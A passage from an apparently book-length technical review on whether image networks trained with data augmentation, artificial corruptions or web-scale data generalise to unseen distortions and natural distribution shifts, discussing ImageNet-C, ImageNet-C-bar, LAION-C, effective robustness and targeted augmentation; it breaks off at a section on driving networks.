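Artificial distortions are convenient for testing whether training on some perturbations helps a network handle others, because the experimenter knows which distortions were in the training data. The experimenter trains one network with some distortions and a baseline network without them, then tests both on distortions that were in neither training set. The baseline's training usually still includes random crops and left-right flips, which are standard for image networks.

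Many of these experiments use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The distortions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for small photographs in ten categories. The usual score is the error rate averaged over all distortions and severities.

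### Leaving one distortion out

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known negative result. Its networks were based on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and were trained to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a single distortion far outperformed human observers on that distortion, but the skill did not carry over to others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

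Geirhos and colleagues then trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks did well on all eight distortions in their training data, but scored about 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that training on speckle noise also protected a model against salt-and-pepper noise. One likely reason is the noise level. Geirhos and colleagues drew their training noise from the whole test range, and at the top of that range salt-and-pepper noise replaced 95% of the pixels. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) used much milder noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They started from a network trained on clean photographs, tuned the noise level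 carefully and left half of every training batch clean. This simple approach beat almost every earlier defence on ImageNet-C, and the best version of their method also improved results on distortions other than noise. Because they changed several things at once, comparing their results with those from 2018 does not isolate the effect of noise level, but it was crucial in their own experiments.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate the noise that caused the classifier the most errors, while training the classifier to classify images correctly despite it. When they let the noise in neighbouring pixels vary together, accuracy on images with snow improved, and they point out that this noise looked like snow.

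### Broad mixtures

The next methods used many distortions at once. AugMix applies ordinary operations such as rotating, shearing and posterising (reducing the number of tones) in random sequences, and blends the results. DeepAugment takes a network built to compress or sharpen images, damages it, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign, and then passes each photograph through it. The photographs remain recognisable but have distortions that nobody designed individually.

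Error rates on CIFAR-10-C fell quickly. A standard network without these methods has an error of about 27%. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) reports 10.9% for AugMix when training also rewards consistent predictions across altered copies of an image, and 7.83% for its own method combined with others. In late 2025, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues) reported 6.46% after training on computer-generated images repainted in the styles of paintings. These results come from different networks, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement.

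Calian and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error of a classifier trained with a simplified DeepAugment goes to zero on distorted images as the amount of data grows. Let $\alpha$ be the unknown distribution of distortions at test time and $\beta$ the distribution used in training. The main condition, called corruption coverage, is that any set of distortions with positive probability under $\alpha$ also has positive probability under $\beta$. The training distortions must also leave the correct label unchanged, and the family of classifiers must contain one that labels everything correctly. The theorem therefore covers distortions that the developer did not know would occur, provided that training could have produced them. It does not apply to distortions in an unseen direction, because they have probability zero under $\beta$.

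### Blur without blur in the training data

To keep their tests fair, researchers removed from the training set any operation that was also a test distortion. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution is too weak. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, overlaying copies of each image that had been randomly altered with a single basic operation, a different one for each network. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had seen. Networks trained with geometric operations such as shifts did much better than the baseline, because several slightly shifted copies of a photograph, laid over one another, look like a blurred photograph. Networks trained with colour operations did no better than the baseline.

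To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe an alteration by what it does to the internal features of a network. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained without the extra distortions. The feature vector of an alteration $t$ is the average change it causes over a sample of images $\mathbb D_S$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

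Two alterations are close if they shift the features in similar ways, even if their algorithms have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many alterations, so the next step is to define the distance from a whole scheme to a test distortion. The obvious choice is the distance between the two means. Mintun and colleagues use the Minimal Sample Distance instead, which is the distance from the average test distortion to the single closest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb A$ from the scheme:

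$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c) = \min_{a\in\mathbb A\sim p_a}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $p_a$ is the distribution of alterations in the scheme and $p_c$ that of the test distortion.

To see why the minimum works better, suppose the features lie on a line and the test distortion is at 10. One scheme puts half its samples at 10 and half at −10, so its mean is 0 and the distance between means is 10. Another puts every sample at 5, so the distance between means is only 5, although this scheme never produces anything like the test distortion. The Minimal Sample Distance is 0 for the first scheme and 5 for the second, which is the right order if a network can learn from a minority of its examples.

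Networks seem able to learn to handle a distortion even when only a small share of the training distortions resemble it. Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) and tested on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noise in the mixture, the distance between means grew in proportion, but the error and the Minimal Sample Distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

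They then tested the measure on a much larger set of schemes, training with each of the $2^9 = 512$ subsets of five geometric and four colour operations, including the empty subset. For every CIFAR-10-C distortion, they compared the ranking of the schemes by distance with the ranking by error. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The poor result for brightness matters for the car camera because darkness is one of the main changes expected in deployment. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness badly because ordinary photographs already vary a lot in brightness.

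The variety of the training images could also explain the correlation. A scheme with more operations produces more varied images, which tends to lower the minimum distance and might also improve training for unrelated reasons. A further experiment makes it less likely that variety is the full explanation. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, ranked them by closeness to the test distortions and trained on subsets of fixed size. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations beat ordinary AugMix by around one percentage point at best. Training on the most distant ones did around five points worse. A developer could not use this ranking to prepare for unknown conditions, because computing it requires the test distortions.

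*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots, where each augmentation helps most with the kind of change it most resembles.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentation methods score well on ImageNet-C because their augmentations resemble its distortions, they should do worse on distortions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They adapted 30 new distortions from image filters available online, then sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. They considered only sets on which a baseline network's average error was within one point of its error on ImageNet-C, so that the search wouldn't simply choose the hardest distortions. From these sets, they kept the ten distortions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C in feature space, including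 checkerboard patterns, concentric waves and the rippled light seen through water. They fixed this selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

The table gives the error on both benchmarks and the improvement over the baseline in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, AutoAugment uses a learned mix of standard operations, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in other visual styles. Adversarial noise is the method of Rusak and colleagues.

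| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
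| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(The last three rows come from networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so their gains are less exact.)

Every augmentation method did worse on the new distortions, but some declined far more than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were almost tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. Mintun and colleagues take this as a point in favour of broad augmentation, because a scheme that produces many kinds of alteration is more likely to include one close to an unforeseen distortion, and adding dissimilar alterations does little harm as long as a similar one is also present. They conclude that robustness to unknown distortions is achievable.

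The benefit of augmentation varies widely between distortions, which the averages do not show. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on a single-frequency wave pattern from 79% to 48%, but on plasma noise, a cloud-like texture, only from 71.7% to 67.9%. Without two of the ten distortions, blue noise and the checkerboard, the average errors of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be within 0.2 points of the baseline, and that of AugMix would be about three points lower than the baseline. In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Patch Gaussian even raised the error on chromatic aberration, which puts coloured fringes around objects, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

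To check whether the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, was harder than ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues tested five strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar, one did about the same on both, and one did about a point worse.

They propose treating the distortions themselves as a data set, with the augmentations as training examples and the benchmark as the test. This data set is tiny, with around ten basic operations for training and 15 distortions for testing. Researchers who adjust their methods to those 15 need another set of distortions, unlike the first, that they do not look at until the end. ImageNet-C includes four extra distortions, but Mintun and colleagues warn that these are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

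Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the 15 main distortions and tests the second on the four spares. One of the spares is speckle noise, and the 15 already include three other kinds of noise. Siedel and colleagues, by contrast, test on both the original and the dissimilar sets, and when they train with noise, they leave out the types that occur in either. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six sensor and transmission faults that ImageNet-C lacks, such as missing scan lines. It sets severity levels by image similarity before testing any model, but different faults at the same level can still differ in difficulty.

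### Augmentations unlike the data can still help

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) found that augmentations can help even when they imitate nothing in the training or test data, although Mintun and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. They took one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and made a class from rotated versions of each. The model had to identify which photograph had been rotated. They then added mirrored or cropped images, which no rotation can produce, to the training set. Both augmentations reduced the error on new rotations, and cropping reduced it a great deal. Cropping also helped when the test used rotations of other photographs from the same ten categories.

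Their main experiments measure what an augmentation is worth in real data. Let $f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on $x$ real images, and $f_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)$ the accuracy with augmentation. The augmentation is then worth

$$f_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

extra images. With 50,000 real images, a scheme called TrivialAug, which applies one of 14 standard operations at random along with flips and crops, was worth about 100,000 more. This benefit shrank as the real data grew, when the test images were ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the stronger augmentations were worth more than any number of extra clean images. In terms of the formula, the accuracy of the network trained on clean images levels off below what the augmented network achieves, so $f_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}$ has no value there.

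These findings are compatible with those of Mintun and colleagues because the two papers compare augmentations with different data. Geiping and colleagues call an augmentation out-of-distribution when its images are unlike the *training* data, whereas the Minimal Sample Distance measures how far an augmentation is from the *test* distortions. TrivialAug consists of the same sort of geometric and colour operations as the 512 schemes, so it can be far from clean photographs and still be close to much of CIFAR-10-C. In that case, the resemblance account predicts its high value on that benchmark.

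The rotation result needs another explanation, because neither crops nor mirror images look much like rotations. Geiping and colleagues found that random augmentation keeps training updates noisy for longer and leads to flatter minima, and Yoo and Yoon base their density account on this flatness. Augmentation therefore seems to have a general effect on training as well as a specific effect on similar distortions. The Patch Gaussian result, 8.8 points on the familiar benchmark and 1.1 on the dissimilar one, suggests that the specific effect can be much larger. The general effect may also matter less for large models, because networks trained with and without augmentation reached about equally flat minima as the data grew. Measuring exchange rates on the dissimilar distortions would separate the two effects more directly.

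### Networks trained on the web

All of these experiments depend on knowing what was in the training data. That was easy when researchers trained on ImageNet, but many vision models are now trained on hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for images with distortions like those in ImageNet-C and easily found examples from all four families. People often post blurred, grainy and heavily compressed photographs online. A high score on ImageNet-C might therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included these distortions.

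Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes and stickers cover it with figures or with patches of other photographs.
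- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

As a check, they compared the features of the distorted images with those of LAION images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of images. The distance was about 70 for the new benchmark and 40 for ImageNet-C. By this measure, the new distortions are further from LAION images than those in ImageNet-C, but the web may still contain images like them.

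They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. To check that the task was possible, they also fine-tuned one large model, pre-trained on LAION images, on more than 336,000 images with these same distortions. The table gives accuracy averaged over five intensities. The best-model column covers only the models for which the paper reports full results.

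| Distortion | Best person | Best model, not trained on the distortions | Large LAION model, before | Same model, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | – | – |
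| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | – | – |

(The paper's tables disagree about the further training on the last two distortions, so those cells are blank.)

The best single model averaged 67.5%, against 55.2% for the best human scores. The human average is a demanding baseline because it combines the top score on each of the six distortions, and each person saw only two of them. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were more robust than networks on nearly every distortion they tested.

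The models' lead over people comes mostly from the checkerboard and from the two distortions that cover the object with shapes or stickers. On the other three distortions, people and models had similar scores. When the object is covered, a good score may not show that the model recognised it. The strongest sticker setting covers about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models were using what remained of the background. A model that identifies a boat from the water around it would do well on this test but badly on a boat in a car park. The models also tended to make different mistakes from people.

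### Scale and chosen perturbations

Instead of choosing perturbations by hand, developers can train on very large image collections. These include many kinds of distortion that no developer selected, and the LAION-C results suggest that the benefit extends to some that the collections probably lack. There was an earlier sign of this in Mintun and colleagues' control experiment, where one of the five strong networks had learned from a large, loosely labelled image collection. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar set. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had a similar error on ImageNet-C, 41.0%, but a much higher one on the dissimilar set, 48.3%. The network trained on loosely labelled images was also larger, so data may not be the only reason, but its robustness clearly depended less on the choice of benchmark.

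Pre-training on web data does not guarantee a high score on LAION-C. Among the medium-sized vision transformers, one pre-trained on LAION's web images scored 36.4%, while one pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a curated collection, scored 47.1%. The two models also divide images into patches of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference. The highest scores came from large models with extensive pre-training, and a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

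When a developer can name and simulate a distortion, training on it directly brings very large gains that scale does not. Accuracy on vertical lines, for example, rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Li and colleagues present this experiment as a check that the task is solvable. They advise against training on the benchmark in general, since it would then stop measuring performance on unseen distortions. For the developer of the car camera, the lesson is to simulate the conditions they can list and use broad pre-training for the rest. Whether either approach helps with real photographs has to be tested separately.

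### Removing the overlap

Augmentation is still a dominant approach to distorted images, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but some researchers now report what happens when they remove the augmentations that overlap with the test. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tests detectors that inspect factory products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Each test image is randomly left unchanged, darkened by up to 60% or zoomed out by up to 15%. Detectors are scored by AUROC, the probability that they rank a random faulty product above a random good one, so chance is 50%. On these images, two of the strongest existing detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3%.

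Efe and Temizel trained two versions of their detector. The full version's training included brightness and zoom augmentations over the same ranges as the test, and it scored 94.9% on clean images and 94.1% on the perturbed mixture. The second version left those augmentations out and scored 93.2% and 92.5%. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness only on the second version. The overlapping augmentations added about 1.7 points on both clean and perturbed images, so they do not explain why the detector's score fell so little under perturbation.

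This is a much better test than one with the overlap left in, but Mintun and colleagues also removed operations by name, and that failed to exclude blur. The second version still trained with noise, blur and posterising. Darkening an image also leaves it with fewer distinct tones, so posterising may have partly prepared the detector for the test. Efe and Temizel acknowledge that the remaining augmentations may have contributed, and they make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position. Their detector also started from DINOv3, a network pre-trained on a very large image collection in which dark photographs and small objects are common, so "unseen" here means absent from the final stage of training.

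## Tests on data from new places, times and sources

An experimenter who blurs a photograph knows what changed and by how much. When a pathology lab receives slides from another hospital, the dyes, the scanner and the mix of patients may all differ, and nobody chose or measured those differences. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this a natural distribution shift, meaning the test set contains only unmodified images. A test made by altering existing images is synthetic.

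When accuracy falls under a natural shift, the tester can't tell which change caused it, and the new data may simply be more difficult. One way to check for extra difficulty is to train on some of the new data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) did this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* for networks that identify birds from recordings. They measured macro F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and counts every species equally. A network trained on recordings from the original microphones scored 23.9% on recordings from three new ones. Another, trained on only 365 clips from the new microphones, scored 51.9% on the same test. So most of the problem was the change of microphone and location.

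### Separating robustness from accuracy

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unusual ones too. A method that raises accuracy on a new test set may therefore have improved the network in general without making it less sensitive to the change in data.

To separate the two, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy under a given shift from accuracy on the ordinary test set. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the ordinary accuracy of a model $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ the fitted curve. The model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

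$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

In their example, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under the shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. If the curve predicted accuracy under the shift of 69% for the first model and 80% for the second, the models' effective robustness would be +6 and −4 points.

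A method can also raise effective robustness $\rho$ just by making a network worse on ordinary images, so Taori and colleagues check whether accuracy under the shift also rose. It often did not rise for networks trained against worst-case pixel changes. On one test of neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points less accuracy on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

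### Do gains on artificial distortions carry over?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as augmentation. Seven of the test conditions were natural shifts. The best known is ImageNetV2, a test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The others were a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, four tests based on video frames, and a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

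Robustness to artificial corruptions transferred little to ImageNetV2. The curve fitted the standard models almost perfectly on that dataset, and most of the robustness methods didn't rise above it. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of performance on new datasets, but models trained with brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness there.

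The main exception was training on much more data, which helped inconsistently. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the curve.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion. They built four datasets, each of which changes something more specific than ImageNetV2 does:

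- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of businesses. The training images come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, and each test set changes the country, the year or the camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion of clothing.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when people posted them online.

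On ImageNet-R, combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same categories went from 7.9% to 8.0%, so a general gain in accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took these results as clear evidence that robustness methods can help with natural shifts.

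Their other two datasets gave the opposite result. The table shows how much each augmentation method improved results, in percentage points, first on ordinary test images and then on shifted ones. Negative numbers mean that the method made results worse.

| Shift | AugMix, ordinary | AugMix, shifted | DeepAugment, ordinary | DeepAugment, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to renditions | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
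| Storefronts, older camera | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Storefronts, 2017 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Storefronts, France | 0.6 | 1.3 | −3.3 | −2.4 |
| Clothing, average of eight changes | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

(The clothing figures are changes in mean average precision, and the others are reductions in error.)

France was by far the hardest of the storefront tests. The baseline's error was 27.2% on new images from the training countries and 56.7% on French images, and AugMix reduced the French error only to 55.4%. On clothing, the gains under shift were no larger than those on ordinary images.

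The two papers differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R themselves and credited the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix with 11.2 points of effective robustness. Both groups also found that no method helped everywhere. Whether a method helps depends mostly on what the test changes. DeepAugment and AugMix disturb texture, which accounts for much of the difference between an embroidered dog and a photographed one, so Mintun and colleagues' account of perceptual similarity would predict a gain on ImageNet-R. Neither method can simulate a change of location, such as from a shop in Ohio to one in Lyon.

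Resemblance between the augmentation and the test condition doesn't fully explain the gains, though. Blanking out random rectangles obviously imitates occlusion, and it raised the score on heavily occluded clothing from 41.2 to 42.6, but repainting the training images in artistic styles raised it more, to 43.2.

### A plain baseline, carefully tuned

All of these ImageNet models were trained on one broad source. A developer with data from several places might do better by training a model on what the places have in common. Researchers call this domain generalisation. The model is trained on several domains, such as hospitals or visual styles, and tested on a new one. Many specialised algorithms exist for this, most of them designed to find features or predictions that stay stable across domains.

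*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven datasets, gave every method the same search over settings and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the specialised methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Under two other rules for choosing the settings, no method beat plain training by more than a percentage point either.

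Every method used the same augmentation on the five datasets of natural images (random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale), so the comparison doesn't measure how much augmentation contributed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think augmentation was one of four reasons their baseline beat earlier published results, along with a larger network, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The baseline matched the specialised methods, but it was right only 47.2% of the time on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations.

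Augmentation can be seen as a way of removing features, since a network trained on randomly coloured images learns to ignore colour. If the practitioner is lucky, the removed features are the misleading ones that vary between domains.

### Choosing what to randomise

Gao and colleagues try to use knowledge of the task, rather than luck, to choose what to randomise. Their targeted augmentation randomises only the input features that vary between sites and don't help to predict the label at sites in general.

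Their clearest case is a network that decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. Stain colour varies between hospitals because they prepare and image slides differently. This colour has no general connection with cancer, but in the training hospitals tumour and normal patches happen to differ in average colour, and a network can exploit that difference. The label depends on the shape and arrangement of the cells. These also vary somewhat between hospitals, because some see more advanced cancers, and this variation is useful for diagnosis.

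The augmentation expresses each image in terms of the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and randomly changes their intensities without changing the shape of the cells. Without augmentation, accuracy at the new hospital was 65.2%. RandAugment, the best generic method, raised it to 75.3%, and changing the dye intensities raised it to 90.5%. Three algorithms that encourage invariance across hospitals, used without augmentation, scored between 62% and 65%.

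Randomising everything that varies between sites discards useful information, although it is simpler. In wildlife photographs, the type of habitat helps narrow down the species, but the exact arrangement of trees behind the animal is misleading. Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it onto other backgrounds, taken only from cameras that had recorded the same species. For birdsong, they pasted calls onto recordings from the same region and varied the apparent microphone settings. They compared each method with a version that used backgrounds from anywhere.

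| Data | No augmentation | Best generic method | Backgrounds from anywhere | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Pathology slides | 65.2 | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |
| Birdsong | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

(Pathology scores are accuracy, and the others are macro F1. All are percentages at new sites.)

A theorem for linear models explains why generic augmentation falls short. Suppose the training data come from $D$ sites and $p$ features vary between sites, only a few of which are useful. Let $C$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible linear model, of a model that ignores all $p$ features. Gao and colleagues prove that if $D < p$, the expected extra error of ordinary training is at least

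$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right),$$

even with unlimited examples from every site. With 50 sites and 505 varying features, that is 90% of $C$. Generic augmentation leaves the bound unchanged, because it makes up for a shortage of examples and the shortage here is of sites. Randomising all $p$ features gives an extra error of exactly $C$, however many sites there are. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough sites to learn the few useful features.

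Like anchor regression, the method depends on knowing something about how sites differ. The pathology developer has to know that stain colour varies and is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and needs a way to change it without altering the cells. The wildlife method needs an outline of each animal and a record of which species each camera has seen. It also assumes that new cameras will be in similar habitats, which Gao and colleagues think reasonable because the animals of Kenya and Guatemala are unlikely to appear in each other's habitats. For the car camera, the colour of the tarmac varies between countries and shouldn't affect the steering. The side of the road people drive on also varies but does affect the steering, so randomising it by mirroring images without changing the steering angle would make the car dangerous.

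Gao and colleagues chose the settings for the pathology and wildlife networks, including the generic baselines, by their scores on data from a hospital and cameras that were in neither the training nor the test set. A developer with data from only one site could not do this. They chose the birdsong settings using only data from the original microphones, and targeted augmentation still gave the best result.

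The gains are much smaller for a model with broad pre-training. Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with a large version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from the web. Changing the stain raised its accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, and pasting animals raised its wildlife score from 43.5% to 45.5%. CLIP without targeted augmentation still did better than the smaller networks with it.

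### Harm that an average conceals

Average accuracy depends on how common each category is in the test set, and that mix may be very different in deployment. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured accuracy separately for each category. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, gradually lowering the minimum crop size to 8% of the image, and averaged results over 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but introducing the crops cut accuracy from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

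The harm carried over to new data when Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted only a new final layer to iNaturalist, a collection with 10,000 categories. On one category, accuracy was 70% without random crops in the original training and 30% with them. Someone who chose the network with the highest average accuracy on ImageNet could get the worst one for the species they cared about. An earlier study, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), had found that random crops lowered accuracy on about 12% of ImageNet categories, including a 22-point drop for cassette players.

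Some of this damage came from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects or fit overlapping categories. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the networks with labels that human annotators had rechecked, and accepted any plausible answer. The number of categories that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Accuracy on barn spiders was now highest with the strongest cropping. The rechecked labels cover only ImageNet, so they do not explain the fall on iNaturalist.

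The remaining losses often occur because augmentation makes a label wrong. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call pictures of wheels cars. Augmenting car images therefore lowers accuracy on the wheel category. This is probably why Balestriero and colleagues could not fix the problem by turning off augmentation for the harmed categories. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed augmentation for the categories that the network was wrongly predicting, which improved accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%. Average accuracy alone would not have shown which categories to change.

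### Models that may have seen the test conditions

Web collections may contain the conditions of a natural-shift test, just as they contain images distorted like those in ImageNet-C. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pre-training on a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, so the renditions in ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that network.

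Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalises well because its training data contains close matches to the test images. They removed such matches for six test sets and retrained the model. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet objects. For each sketch, they used CLIP's features to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed about 8 million of 201 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas the effective robustness curve predicts about 14% for a model trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy. Close matches to the test images therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage.

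However, deleting sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch leaves sketches of cats, from which a model could still learn how sketches work in general. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. They estimate that renditions made up at least 6.4%, or about 12 million images, of the training set left after the 2023 study removed close matches to six test sets. CLIP models trained on a new set of 57 million images, filtered to contain only photographs, did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web-scale data gives only an illusion of generalising to new domains.

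"Illusion" is a strong word for a model that does recognise sketches, and the 2024 study also found some generalisation between photographs and renditions. If a model works in the deployment conditions because it saw them in training, that is a good enough reason for a developer. But if it scores well on sketches because it saw sketches in training, the score is weak evidence about conditions that are rare on the web. Photographs of dark, snowy streets are easy to find online, so the car's developer may benefit from them without collecting any. A manufacturer that installs a new type of sensor can't rely on web data in the same way.

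## Robots and vehicles trained on varied simulations and shifted views

Unlike an image classifier's mistakes, a steering network's mistakes affect its next input, because the camera moves with the car. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few views from near the edge. A network that drifts towards the edge therefore sees views it has barely trained on and is likely to make further mistakes. Augmentation can supply the missing views, provided the developer also works out the right action for each one.

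### Teaching a car to recover

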